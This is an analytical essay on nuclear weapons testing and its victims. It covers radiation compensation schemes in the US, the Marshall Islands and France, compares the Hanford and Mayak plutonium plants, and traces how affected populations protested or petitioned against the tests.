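People who lived under fallout from the first nuclear explosion were among the last to qualify for radiation exposure payments. KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026) describes a retired teacher who received her money 38 days after applying, about 80 years after the Trinity test. Idaho residents lobbied for decades before the law covered their state, as East Idaho News' *Are you an Idaho Downwinder?* (2026) notes.

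The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) still did not cover Guam in 2026, although a National Academies committee had concluded in 2005 that fallout from the Pacific tests had reached the island and that its people should qualify. On 17 August 2026, Guam's delegate to Congress, James Moylan, introduced a bill to add the island, according to *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026). The other additions include Colorado, Montana and the remaining parts of Nevada and Arizona, according to *RECA FAQs* from Rep. Moylan's office. Las Vegas is among the places currently left out, according to *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims* (Kimball, 2025).

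The list of cancers also excludes people. Two friends of Tina Cordova, who campaigned for New Mexico's inclusion, cannot claim because they have prostate and bone cancer, according to KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026). The bill would cover both diseases and raise the payment to $150,000. Downwinders who took the original $50,000 get no additional payment, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation* (2026).

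The new $100,000 payment is worth less than the $50,000 set in 1990, which had the buying power of about $123,000 in 2025. RECA also pays many people whom fallout did not make ill. Under the old rules, the government had approved 27,311 downwinder claims from parts of three states, while the draft estimate that the National Academies reviewed in 2003 was about 11,000 deaths in the whole country. Paying people whom fallout did not harm is hard to avoid because nobody can tell which cancers the tests caused.

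### The Marshall Islands and France

RECA bars claims already covered by the Marshall Islands' settlement with the United States. Under that 1986 agreement, the United States paid $150 million to settle all claims from the tests, and a Nuclear Claims Tribunal in the Marshalls decided the awards. The Tribunal awarded about $96 million for illnesses and more than $2 billion for damaged land. To pay these awards, it had only $45.75 million of the settlement, plus what it could draw from the fund's investments. Many claimants died before they received the full amount for their illnesses, and the people of Bikini and Enewetak received less than 1 per cent of their land awards. American courts refused to make the United States pay the rest, and the US government treats the settlement as final.

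France passed its compensation law in January 2010, half a century after its first test. Officials could refuse a claim if they judged the risk from the tests negligible, and in the early years they refused nearly all claims. Parliament removed that clause in 2017 and a year later brought in the 1 millisievert threshold. By 2024 officials had recognised roughly a thousand victims. In June 2025 a parliamentary inquiry into the Polynesian tests recommended abolishing the threshold and called for an apology.

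### Late payments from another budget

Researchers led by Stephen Schwartz at the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, estimated in 1998 that the United States had spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons since 1940, in 1996 prices. About $409 billion of that went on building and testing the bombs. RECA's payments total about $3.7 billion, less than 1 per cent of the $409 billion even before adjusting for inflation. The scheme for weapons-plant workers has paid over $20 billion, including medical bills. Together, payments to victims under the two schemes come to about a twentieth of what the bombs cost.

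The eventual cost of the 2025 expansion is uncertain. Kimball cites a Congressional Budget Office figure of $7.7 billion, while Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* cites $49.5 billion in budget authority, or permission to spend. The claims so far fit the lower figure better. Approving all 67,000 claims filed so far at $100,000 each would cost $6.7 billion, though people have another year to file.

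The Atomic Energy Commission exposed these people to radiation, but it provides none of the money for their compensation under the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, because Congress abolished it in 1975. OpenOMB's *Payment to Radiation Exposure Compensation Trust Fund* shows $2.18 billion for fiscal 2026 going through a Justice Department account.

An official in 1953 who foresaw RECA would still have had little reason to change his mind. Prices rose almost fivefold between 1953 and 1990, so a $50,000 payment in 1990 was worth about $10,000 in 1953 money. Discounted at 3 per cent a year over those 37 years, that $10,000 comes to about $3,400, less than a typical American family earned in 1953.

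The same reasoning can be put in terms of the cost share. Future compensation adds

q × f × c / (1 + r)^T

to the share, where q is the chance that anyone pays, f the fraction of the payment that falls on the decision-maker or his agency, c the fraction of the harm that the payment covers, r the discount rate and T the delay in years. Take the most favourable case, in which the agency itself is certain to pay for all of the harm, so q, f and c are all 1. At 3 per cent, a 37-year delay still leaves a share of 0.34, enough to stop the dangerous test in the first example, where the break-even share was 0.1. If the chance of payment is only one in five, the share falls to 0.07 and the test goes ahead. An 80-year delay like New Mexico's brings it to 0.09 even if payment is certain. Under RECA f was zero for the AEC, so the delay hardly mattered.

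### Whether later liability still deters

An agency may still take more care after a disaster, even once the officials responsible have retired, because its lawyers remember old cases.

American agencies took the threat of lawsuits seriously, as when the AEC gave Kodak its fallout forecasts. But Kodak could show within days that fallout had fogged its film, and it could afford to go to court. A child in St George whose cancer might appear twenty years later did not pose the same legal threat. An agency that responds to the risk of being sued will protect the people most able to sue, who may not be the ones in most danger.

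Fear of liability can also lead an agency to focus on managing the evidence instead of reducing the hazard. Christensen found that from 1954 some AEC representatives investigated the sheep deaths and released information partly to discourage lawsuits and win any that were filed, because they thought testing had to continue. The appeals court did not accept that this was fraud. Still, victims of a secret program usually depend on the agency's own records, so an agency that expects to be sued has a reason to keep fewer records.

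A department that has to pay for the harm it caused may fight the claims, as the Energy Department has at Hanford. Washington state made it easier in 2018 for sick workers there to win compensation, and the department has since spent nearly $12 million contesting claims, according to IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened*. It appealed all but seven of the decisions in which the state approved claims filed between 2023 and mid-2026, though workers have won nearly nine out of ten such disputes. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that having to pay deters harm, because the department could be contesting claims over past exposures, which it can no longer prevent, while protecting its present workers.

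Liability probably deters better when it comes quickly and falls on whoever can prevent the harm. After federal agents raided Rocky Flats in 1989, Rockwell lost the contract to run the plant, and in 1992 it paid an $18.5 million fine for environmental crimes. In 1988 Congress also gave the Energy Department the power to fine many of its contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules. Both penalties could affect a company while it still had work to lose, but they came about 25 years after the United States stopped testing bombs in the open air.

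## Whether democratic accountability reduced the harm to others

Officials in a democracy can face more than lawsuits and fines. Voters can remove them, legislators can question them and newspapers can embarrass them. If these pressures made officials bear a larger share of the consequences of their decisions, democratic weapons programs should have hurt fewer people than the Soviet one did.

There are at least three views of what accountability achieved. The reduction view is that elections and courts made officials take more of the harm into account. If so, democratic programs should have done less harm than those of dictatorships, even to people without votes. The displacement view is that officials protected voters by moving hazards onto people who couldn't vote. The gap in harm between these two groups should then be wider in democracies than in dictatorships. The acknowledgement view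 is that accountability changed little at the time. Both kinds of government should then have done similar harm, with democracies admitting it and paying compensation sooner.

### Hanford and Mayak

The plutonium plants at Hanford and Mayak allow the closest comparison because they made the same material by similar methods. Hanford began production in 1944, and Mayak, in the southern Urals, started its first reactor in 1948.

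The historian Kate Brown compared the Hanford and Mayak plants in her book *Plutopia* and sums up her argument in an interview, Carnegie Council's *Plutopia* (2017). Each plant had a subsidised town for its permanent workers, Richland in America and Ozersk in the Soviet Union, with good housing, schools and medical care. The US government owned Richland and a company ran it, with no private property and no local elections until 1958. In Brown's view, people in both towns gave up civil rights and a safe place to live for a higher standard of living. Each plant employed some 40,000 to 50,000 people over four decades, but she found only one whistleblower at Mayak, a KGB agent, and none at Hanford before the 1980s.

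Hamblin (2014), in *Plutonium Towns in the Cold War*, finds Kate Brown's *Plutopia* unclear about who was responsible, since it describes both governments that deceived residents and residents who chose not to look. Many people in Richland defended the plant because they made their living from it, so they might have voted to accept the same risks in exchange for their livelihoods.

Workers at Mayak received much higher doses than workers at Hanford. *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers occupationally exposed* (Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues, 2018) covers 22,377 people from Mayak's main plants. Their average dose from gamma rays in 1951 was 0.3 sievert, or 30 rem, twice what the American plant limit then allowed in a year. Over their careers they averaged about 0.5 sievert, and 17 per cent received more than 1 sievert. Monitored Hanford workers averaged just under 0.03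 sievert. The Hanford figure includes many people who seldom went near a reactor, but that can't explain most of a nearly twentyfold difference. Even *Reanalysis of Hanford data*, by critics of the official studies, attributes only about 3 per cent of the Hanford workers' cancer deaths before 1987 to external radiation.

Brown argues that the averages hide the worst exposures. She says both plants took permanent staff off contaminated jobs when their badges showed too high a dose. Mayak then replaced them with soldiers and prisoners, and Hanford with soldiers and migrant labourers, many of them from minorities. Wilson Center's *Plutopia*, a summary of her 2013 talk, reports her claim that neither plant monitored its temporary workers. This is doubtful for Hanford, because a guide to worker doses there from the CDC, the American public health agency, concludes that everyone entering a controlled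 radiation area apparently had to wear a dosimeter. But dosimeters don't measure what a worker inhales. NIOSH (2007), the federal institute for occupational health, decided that some Hanford workers might have had substantial internal doses and that the work had endangered their health.

### The Techa and the Columbia

Mayak's waste store filled up in 1949. Kojevnikov (2014), in *Plutopia forever*, a review of Brown's book, explains that managers did not dare stop production, so they released the waste into the Techa, a small river. The waste contained about 2.75 million curies (a curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second), 95 per cent of it released between March 1950 and November 1951, according to *Breast cancer incidence following low-dose rate environmental exposure*. People downstream drank and cooked with the river water, and nobody told them what was in it.

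*Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents Close* (Standring, Dowdall and Strand, 2009) counts 41 villages with 23,500 people on the river in 1950. Officials began to restrict use of the water in 1951 and moved about 7,500 people away between 1953 and 1961. By the time they were moved, the average dose in their villages ranged from 0.035 to 1.7 sieverts. The highest figure is close to the dose on Rongelap, though the villagers received theirs over years.

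Ethnic discrimination does not clearly explain which villages officials left in place. The nearest of them, Muslyumovo, is almost entirely Bashkir, a Muslim minority, but the next one downstream is mostly Russian, and Tatars and Bashkirs made up only about a quarter of the exposed population. Nearly all the villagers were poor and rural, whatever their ethnicity.

Soviet doctors monitored the villagers for decades without telling them why. Brown says 97 per cent of them have some chronic illness, a figure that is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Lyudmila Krestinina and her colleagues estimated in 2005 that radiation had caused about 2.5 per cent of the villagers' deaths from solid cancers and 63 per cent of their much rarer deaths from leukaemia.

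Hanford released up to 19,000 curies a day into the Columbia River, according to Brown. Most of it was short-lived material in reactor cooling water, and the Columbia carries hundreds of times as much water as the Techa. The plant kept its most radioactive waste in tanks, dozens of which later leaked.

Hanford's and Mayak's releases to the air were much more alike. Hanford released about 740,000 curies of iodine-131, most of it by 1947, and estimates for Mayak are around a million curies. Both plants dissolved fuel before its iodine had decayed, to get the plutonium sooner. In the "Green Run" of December 1949, Hanford deliberately dissolved very fresh fuel as an experiment in tracing the cloud. This notorious release accounted for only about 1 per cent of Hanford's iodine, far less than routine production released in 1945.

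Brown estimates that each plant released a total of 350 million curies, almost four times her figure for Chernobyl. Later estimates for Chernobyl are near 380 million, which would make the three releases about equal. Total curies are a poor measure of harm, because a curie of an isotope that decays on its way down the Columbia adds as much to the total as a curie of strontium in a villager's bones.

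### The explosion of 1957

On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak overheated and exploded. About 90 per cent of the radioactive material fell close to the site, and the wind carried the rest north-east over an area where some 270,000 people lived. A local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. Officials moved the 1,054 residents of the three nearest villages within about ten days, after they had received an average bone marrow dose of 0.57 sievert. In all, officials evacuated about 10,200 people.

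Brown's book describes a "megaton nuclear explosion". Hamblin objects that a megaton would be about fifty times the Hiroshima bomb, that Brown elsewhere calls the explosion the size of Hiroshima, and that her main evidence that it was nuclear comes from one of her contacts. Standring and colleagues call it a thermal explosion, which fits a tank of drying chemical waste whose cooling had failed. Brown's larger point holds whatever the explosion's size or type, since soldiers and prisoners did much of the clean-up and their injuries therefore stayed out of the plant's own safety record.

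| | Hanford | Mayak |
|---|---|---|
| Average career dose, external | just under 0.03 sievert | about 0.5 sievert |
| Main release to a river | Cooling water, mostly short-lived isotopes | Liquid from plutonium separation |
| Iodine-131 released to the air | about 740,000 curies | about 1 million curies |
| People moved because of releases | None | about 17,700 |
| Officials disclosed the main releases | 1986 | 1989 and after |

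The last row offers little evidence that elections led governments to disclose harm sooner. Farmers near Hanford waited about forty years to learn of the iodine, and got the documents only after journalists and local campaigners had pressed for them. Meanwhile, irrigation had brought new farmers to land near the plant, and nobody told them either. The Soviet government admitted the 1957 explosion in June 1989, three months after its first competitive elections, although the exiled scientist Zhores Medvedev had revealed it in 1976.

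### How much of the gap was political

Workers' doses are the strongest evidence that democratic accountability reduced harm, but the Soviet Union differed from the United States in much more than its politics. The war had wrecked much of its economy, its leaders believed an American attack was possible, and Stalin's managers worked under threat of prison. Haste alone doesn't explain the high doses at Mayak, because Hanford was also rushed in 1944 and 1945 and kept its workers' doses low. Money probably mattered more, since Hanford had the equipment to handle fuel from behind thick shielding and could afford to build more waste tanks.

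*Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models using Monte Carlo* attributes the Mayak exposures to inadequate knowledge of radioactive materials. That reasonably explains the plutonium that workers inhaled, since monitoring for it began only in the 1960s. It explains their gamma exposure less well. Mayak workers wore film badges from the start, according to *Incidence risk of hepatobiliary malignant neoplasms in the cohort of workers chronically*, and the Soviet Union had adopted general safety rules in 1948. Managers had the badge readings but carried on anyway. Some managers took large doses themselves, as Kojevnikov points out, so contempt for the workers can't fully explain the exposures.

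The timing makes elections an unlikely cause. Hanford's doses were already low in 1945, when voters and most of Congress didn't know what the plant made. Its staff also cut the iodine releases steeply in the late 1940s, when the public didn't know about them and so couldn't press for cuts. At Mayak, the average yearly dose fell to 0.05 sievert by 1960 under a one-party state. By then the Soviet Union had its bombs, and its doctors had seen enough sick workers to limit how long people could stay in dangerous areas.

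Fear of what Congress or a court might do after the war may still have made Hanford's managers careful. If so, it protected the workers better than the farmers, because the workers wore radiation badges that could have shown their exposure, while the farmers had no measurements.

### Uranium mines in America and East Germany

The company Wismut mined uranium in East Germany, at first under full Soviet ownership. It began in 1946 in the Erzgebirge, the mountains where doctors had first identified the miners' cancer, so ignorance is an even weaker excuse there than in Colorado. Labour offices conscripted many of the early miners. They drilled dry rock with almost no ventilation, which filled the air with silica dust as well as radon.

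Germany's radiation protection office studied about 59,000 Wismut men and found that nearly 4,000 had died of lung cancer by the end of 2013. The men studied averaged about 280 working level months of exposure, which isn't comparable with the Colorado Plateau average of 806 because the German study includes men hired as late as 1989 and the American one only men who had started by 1960. The dates at which conditions improved are a more useful comparison. Wismut introduced better ventilation and wet drilling from the mid-1950s, and men hired from 1960 onwards averaged only about 17 working level months over their careers. The strict American limit didn't take effect until 1971.

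East Germany also paid earlier. By 1990 it had recognised more than 5,000 lung cancers among Wismut workers as an occupational disease, while Congress first compensated American miners that same year. This fits poorly with all three views, including the acknowledgement view, which implies that democracies pay sooner. The explanation may simply be that Germany had put the disease on its compensation list before either East Germany or Wismut existed, and that a single state company is easier to ventilate than hundreds of small private mines. Even so, American miners gained little from living in a democracy, although their government had the same medical literature and far more money.

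### Testing on other people's land

Britain and France look like the clearest cases of displacement, since neither exploded a nuclear bomb at home. But crowding is part of the reason, as no part of England is as empty as the Australian desert. Better evidence comes from 1960, when the French government proposed underground tests at Argentella, a disused mine in Corsica, then dropped the idea after large protests and continued testing in Algeria.

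Some of the people exposed to nuclear tests could vote. French Polynesians were French citizens with a deputy in Paris, but there were too few of them to matter in a national election. Australia was also a democracy, and its government invited the British to test there. *Opposing Nuclear Weapons Testing in the Global South* attributes the weak Australian opposition of the 1950s to official secrecy, newspapers that censored themselves, a pro-British prime minister and the exclusion of the affected Aboriginal people from voting.

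The United States tested small bombs in Nevada but moved its largest tests, a hundred or a thousand times bigger, to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, whose people had no vote in American elections. This fits displacement as well, but choosing a remote site for a large explosion doesn't by itself show that elections drove the choice. The Soviet Union, a dictatorship with no voters to please, also kept its largest tests away from its cities. It moved them from Kazakhstan to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and removed the Nenets families who lived there. The evidence from Corsica, where citizens actually refused, therefore deserves more weight.

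### Why American oversight was weak

Congress had unusual formal power over the AEC. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, which could see secret documents and which the AEC had to keep informed. But most of its members wanted more bombs and more reactors, and they often pressed the AEC to go faster. Other committees, which might have been more sceptical, had little access.

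The AEC both ran the program and judged its safety, so officials who raised the alarm were asking colleagues to slow down their own work. Wilhelm Hueper, who had tried to tell Colorado doctors about the European lung cancers, reported that the AEC's Shields Warren asked for his dismissal. Hueper kept his job, but another physician told ACHRE that Hueper's superiors forbade him to travel west of the Mississippi for research. Congress did not split up the AEC until 1975, and even then the department that ran the weapons plants still oversaw their safety.

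St George and the uranium miners also had few votes, no more than a few thousand each. Many of the Navajo miners couldn't vote at all when the mining began. Arizona and New Mexico kept most people on reservations from voting until 1948, and Utah until 1957. Duncan Holaday, who had measured the radon, later said he hadn't gone public because he doubted Washington would notice a "little Utah tweet".

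### The hearings of 1957 and 1959

Congress began to press harder once fallout reached everyone. By 1957, strontium-90 from large hydrogen bombs was appearing in milk across the country. In May and June that year, a subcommittee under Chet Holifield held eight days of public hearings, where geneticists and AEC scientists disagreed about whether any dose was safe. Holifield supported the program, but he complained afterward that the AEC habitually played down the danger.

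The dispute resumed in 1959 over how long strontium stayed in the upper atmosphere. The AEC's Willard Libby had estimated about seven years. In March, Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, released a letter in which a Defense Department general put it at two. If debris comes down sooner, it has less time to spread around the world, so more of it lands in the northern latitudes where most Americans live. The committee held further hearings in May, and in August President Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council.

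The hearings made agencies release information they had been withholding, and they produced a new institution within months, although the AEC and the Pentagon both had seats on it. They didn't stop any tests, since the United States had already suspended testing in October 1958 because of negotiations with the Soviet Union.

Congress did much less for the miners. Holaday testified in 1959 that early American mines had contained considerably more radioactive gas than the European mines described in the medical literature. Holifield had pressed the AEC about fallout, which had put strontium in his own constituents' milk. But in 1967 he attacked the labor secretary for limiting radiation in the mines, whose workers mostly lived in other states.

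### Which view fits which harm

The case that democratic accountability reduced harm is strongest for worldwide fallout, which many voters knew they were exposed to. Even there, accountability explains the pressure on officials better than it explains the end of open-air testing. It may also have reduced harm to workers inside the plants, but this is unproven, because wealth explains much of the gap with Mayak and doses at Hanford were already low before any public scrutiny.

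The British and French tests and the largest American ones fit the idea that accountability displaced harm onto other people, but the Soviet Union displaced its tests too. Accountability seems to have added a veto for some places, such as Corsica, but not for others, such as Rongelap. Outsiders also did the hazardous work at the plutonium plants under both democratic and Soviet rule, which suggests that managers wanted to protect trained staff and a clean safety record whether or not they answered to voters.

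For the miners, the people of St George and the farmers around Hanford, the acknowledgement view is closest to the truth, though East Germany shows that acknowledgement doesn't require democracy. At Hanford, the acknowledgement was at least thorough once it came. *Comparison of doses and risks obtained from dose reconstructions for historical operations* (2003) lists five American sites, including Hanford and Nevada, for which researchers had completed public dose reconstructions in the previous 12 years. The CDC also commissioned a study of thyroid disease in 3,440 people who had been exposed to Hanford's iodine as young children. It found no link between dose and disease, but many downwinders didn't believe the result.

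## How affected populations gained a say over nuclear testing

Where elections gave people near nuclear tests little or no influence, they and their supporters petitioned the United Nations, marched, measured fallout themselves, went to court and, in one case, rejected the plans before any bomb went off.

### The Marshallese petition

As inhabitants of a UN trust territory, the Marshallese could complain to the UN's Trusteeship Council, and they did so on 20 April 1954, seven weeks after the Bravo test. *Petition from the Marshallese People* (United States Mission to the United Nations, 1954) reproduces the text. Eleven members of a committee of the Marshallese Congress and 100 other citizens signed it. American officials suspected that sympathetic Americans had written it. Dwight Heine, the superintendent of schools, who helped write the petition, said the group had worked on it daily for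 nearly a month. He had found the word "lethal" in a dictionary because the draft used "danger" too often.

The petitioners first asked the United States to stop all tests in the islands immediately. If the tests were "absolutely necessary for the eventual well being of all the people of this world" and no other site was available, they asked for precautions, including moving people to a safe distance beforehand, teaching them safety measures and setting aside money for lost land. They pointed out that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if they had known not to drink the water.

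The Council voted on the petition in July. According to Gerig's State Department memorandum, *Trusteeship Council Action on the Marshallese Petition Concerning Nuclear Tests*, a Soviet proposal to end the tests got one vote. India proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether a trustee could legally test bombs on its trust territory, but seven countries, including Australia and New Zealand, voted that down. The Council then voted 9 to 3 for a Belgian, British and French resolution that let the tests continue with precautions. The United States, which was conducting the tests, was one of the nine.

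The United States exploded its next bomb in the islands six days after the date on the petition, and 53 of the 67 tests there took place after that date. When it announced another series in 1956, the committee petitioned again. *Petitions of the Marshallese and Related Actions* (McCool, 1956), an AEC file, includes the new petition, in which the islanders wrote that the Americans had ignored their first request but partly met the second. The draft American reply used the petitioners' own phrase, "absolutely necessary", to justify the new tests, and listed a danger zone without inhabited islands, monitors on 16 islands and aircraft to track the clouds. The Council approved again, by 9 votes to 4.

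The islanders had included a fallback request that the United States could grant without stopping the tests. They may have judged correctly that they would get nothing else. Mason Sears, the American representative on the Council, warned Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in 1954 that after a second accident even the closest allies might not support further tests. No later test exposed islanders as heavily as Bravo had. But Bravo had also injured Japanese fishermen and exposed American servicemen, so the task force would probably have tightened its precautions even without the petition.

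### Mass protest in Japan and Kazakhstan

The fishermen were the 23 crew members of the Lucky Dragon, a tuna boat that had been outside the announced danger zone. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis, which he could have caught from his blood transfusions.

*Why did the Japanese Antinuclear Movement Fail to Contribute to the Treaty* (Koike and Wang, 2023) describes how protest spread through local government. On 27 March 1954, the council of Yaizu, home port of the Lucky Dragon, a fishing boat contaminated by fallout from a US test, passed a resolution against nuclear weapons. Both houses of parliament passed their own within ten days. In May, residents of Suginami, a district of Tokyo, started a petition against hydrogen bombs.

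The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *History of Hiroshima* calls the popular story that Suginami's housewives spontaneously started the campaign "historical lore", because experienced peace activists were quick to act and the signature drive began elsewhere. *The opening of the nationwide movement against atomic and hydrogen bombs* (Ubuki, 1982) found that groups independent of the international peace movement mostly led the campaign, which is evidence against some opponents' claim that it was a communist front.

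The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment* gives 20 million signatures by the end of 1955, *How Japan Learned About* gives 32 million, and Koike and Wang give more than 35 million in all. Even the lowest figure is over a fifth of Japan's population.

The campaign's clearest results were inside Japan. The government included money for radiation victims in its 1955 budget, and in April 1957, almost twelve years after the bombings, parliament passed a law on medical care for the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Japan relied on American protection, and its government was reluctant to demand an end to American tests.

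The reaction to Bravo reached the top of the American government. According to the official *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a halt to testing on 2 April 1954, and at about the same time Dulles suggested to President Eisenhower that they explore ending hydrogen bomb tests. The National Security Council's *Proposal for an International Moratorium on Future Tests of Nuclear Weapons* records that the Defense Department was opposed, and in June Dulles also opposed the idea. On 5 February, before Bravo, Thomas Murray of the AEC had already proposed a moratorium on the largest tests, so the protests don't fully explain the discussion. A year later, Murray wanted nothing to interfere with the much smaller tests in Nevada.

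The Japanese movement later divided over politics. Communist organisers wanted to campaign against the American alliance and were unwilling to condemn Soviet tests, while others wanted to keep to humanitarian aims. In 1959 conservatives in Hiroshima's prefectural assembly cut off the subsidy for the movement's annual conference.

In December 1959 a team of 19, most of them Ghanaians, set out from Accra to occupy the French test site at Reggane, 2,100 miles away. French forces stopped them in what is now Burkina Faso, and France exploded its first nuclear bomb two months later.

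Protest achieved much more in Kazakhstan thirty years later. In February 1989 radioactive gas leaked from underground tests at Semipalatinsk and drifted over the nearby town of Chagan. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet legislature, denounced the tests on television and called a public meeting. The resulting movement called itself Nevada-Semipalatinsk in solidarity with people near the American site, including the Western Shoshone. It collected more than a million signatures to close the Kazakh site.

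The Soviet government cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989, by the usual count, and held none at Semipalatinsk after October of that year. Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's president, closed the site on 29 August 1991, a week after the failed coup in Moscow and 42 years to the day after the first Soviet nuclear test.

The protesters were lucky in their timing. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had already suspended testing for a year and a half from 1985, and he had relaxed the controls that would once have made such a movement impossible. But a general Soviet wish to stop doesn't explain why testing ended first in Kazakhstan, where a million people had objected. The government was still willing to test elsewhere, and it moved its program to Novaya Zemlya, where it exploded one more bomb in October 1990.

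### Baby teeth and the treaty of 1963

In December 1958 the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey. Parents filled in a card giving the child's date of birth, where the mother had lived during pregnancy and whether the child had been breastfed or bottle-fed. In return the child received a badge.

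The body handles strontium much like calcium, so strontium-90 from fallout ends up in bones and teeth. Bone constantly replaces its minerals, but a tooth keeps most of what it took up while forming. A front tooth lost at seven therefore records the diet around the time of birth. A single tooth contained too little strontium-90 to measure reliably, so researchers at Washington University pooled teeth from children born at about the same time, extracted the strontium and measured its radioactivity.

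Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961. The baby teeth of children born in 1954 contained about four times as much strontium-90 as those of children born in 1951. Later analyses found roughly 50 times as much in children born around 1963 as in those born before the large tests. By 1970 the committee had collected some 300,000 teeth.

The survey measured exposure rather than illness, and even at its peak, strontium-90 added only a small fraction of the dose that children received from natural sources. The government already knew about the exposure. The AEC had been collecting human bones to measure it since 1953, at first in secret, and scientists had published strontium figures by 1957. But the St Louis committee had its own evidence, which a great many families had helped gather.

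On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *The legacy of nuclear testing*, a campaign booklet, credits worldwide protest with prompting leaders to negotiate it. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, later gave Linus Pauling and two protest groups, Women Strike for Peace and SANE, the main credit for moving Kennedy towards the treaty. When Kennedy presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with "cancer in their bones" and said the harm was "not a statistical issue".

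The baby tooth survey itself is harder to credit for the treaty. Negotiations had begun in October 1958, before the survey, and the 1961 results covered only children born through 1954. The survey more likely helped build support for the treaty when it went to the Senate, which approved it 80 to 19. Kennedy had other reasons to want a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and he hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, especially to China.

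The treaty ended most of the fallout but not the tests. Most of the explosions in Nevada came after it, underground.

### Australia and New Zealand against France

France did not sign the treaty and continued testing in the open air at Moruroa. In May 1973, newly elected Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which both countries had earlier voted against consulting about the Marshall Islands. They argued that France had no right to drop fallout on their territory.

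In June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 to tell France to avoid tests that dropped radioactive fallout on Australia or New Zealand until it had decided the cases the two countries had brought. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and resumed testing in July. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board.

In June 1974 the French government announced that it would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was over. One test in that series, Centaure, contaminated Tahiti in July while the case was still before the court. In December the judges ruled by 9 votes to 6 that France's public statements were legally binding. Because Australia and New Zealand now had what they wanted, the court found no dispute left to settle and never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

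The lawsuit probably hastened France's move to underground testing, but France already had the means to make that move and faced other pressure to do so. French engineers had tested underground in Algeria from 1961, trade unions were boycotting French goods, and Peru had broken off relations. The Polynesians benefited from the move, but they had no part in the case because only states can sue in that court. France exploded another 147 bombs beneath their atolls by 1996.

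The Marshall Islands became independent in 1986 and could then bring its own cases to the International Court of Justice. In 2014 it sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to disarm, according to the Nuclear Museum, but the court rejected the case two years later.

### Point Hope's refusal

In 1958 the AEC proposed to blast a harbour out of the coast of north-west Alaska with nuclear explosives, about 30 miles from Point Hope, an Iñupiat village of some 300 people. Edward Teller promoted the plan, Project Chariot, as an example of peaceful uses for the bomb. The AEC first planned to use 2.4 megatons and later cut this to 280 kilotons. Alaskan business leaders doubted the value of a harbour that would be frozen for most of the year, so the AEC began to describe the project as an experiment.

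The village council voted unanimously against Chariot in November 1959, before the AEC had sent anyone to consult it. Officials came in March 1960, and the villagers recorded the meeting. According to Dan O'Neill, who wrote a history of the project, the officials told them that nuclear tests had never injured anyone. Fallout from the Bravo test had injured Marshall Islanders six years earlier. The villagers objected at once, and a year later they wrote to Kennedy.

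Biologists the AEC had hired to study the area gave them further grounds. Lichen takes up fallout directly from the air, caribou eat the lichen and people eat the caribou, so Arctic villagers can receive much larger doses than the fallout on the ground would suggest. The St Louis committee collecting baby teeth publicised these findings in 1961.

The AEC shelved Chariot in August 1962 and said other tests would supply the data. One of them, Sedan, had dug a crater almost 400 metres wide in Nevada the month before. The AEC never said that Point Hope's refusal had influenced it, but the opposition had helped delay the project long enough for Sedan to make it unnecessary. The village's refusal was also easier to respect than Rongelap's would have been, because nobody could seriously claim that national survival depended on an icebound harbour.

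Even then, Point Hope did not control what happened on the land. That same month, government scientists buried radioactive soil from Nevada near the site to see how water would spread it, and the villagers did not find out until 1992.

### Who else the fallout reached

Of the exposed populations, the people of Point Hope came closest to winning on their own, though scientists in Alaska and St Louis helped them. The Marshallese had little support from any government whose cooperation the United States needed, and they won only precautions. The three largest nuclear powers stopped open-air testing after fallout had reached their own citizens' milk, and France stopped its open-air tests after two foreign governments had objected.

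Each government's concessions also depended on who was complaining. Australians wanted to be rid of fallout, and underground testing achieved that. Polynesians who wanted France to stop testing at the atolls altogether waited another 22 years. Similarly, the 1963 treaty did more for children in St Louis than for families living next to the Semipalatinsk test site, where underground tests continued to shake the ground and sometimes released gas.

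Votes still matter in the United States. Kimball attributes the 2025 revival of radiation compensation partly to Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, whose support Republican leaders needed for a much larger bill that passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50. Constituents near St Louis had pressed him about waste from the wartime bomb project. New Mexico's downwinders benefited from his bargaining position, but Guam, which has no senators, was left out.

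### Could governments simply afford to stop?

Much of the record fits the rival explanation that governments gave up tests only once they no longer needed them. The United States showed in 1957 that it could contain a nuclear explosion underground, and six years later it agreed to ban all tests except those underground. It conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and then spent heavily on computer simulation. France justified its final test series in 1995 and 1996 partly by the need for data to make its simulations reliable. In 1996 the UN adopted a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, though it has never entered into force.

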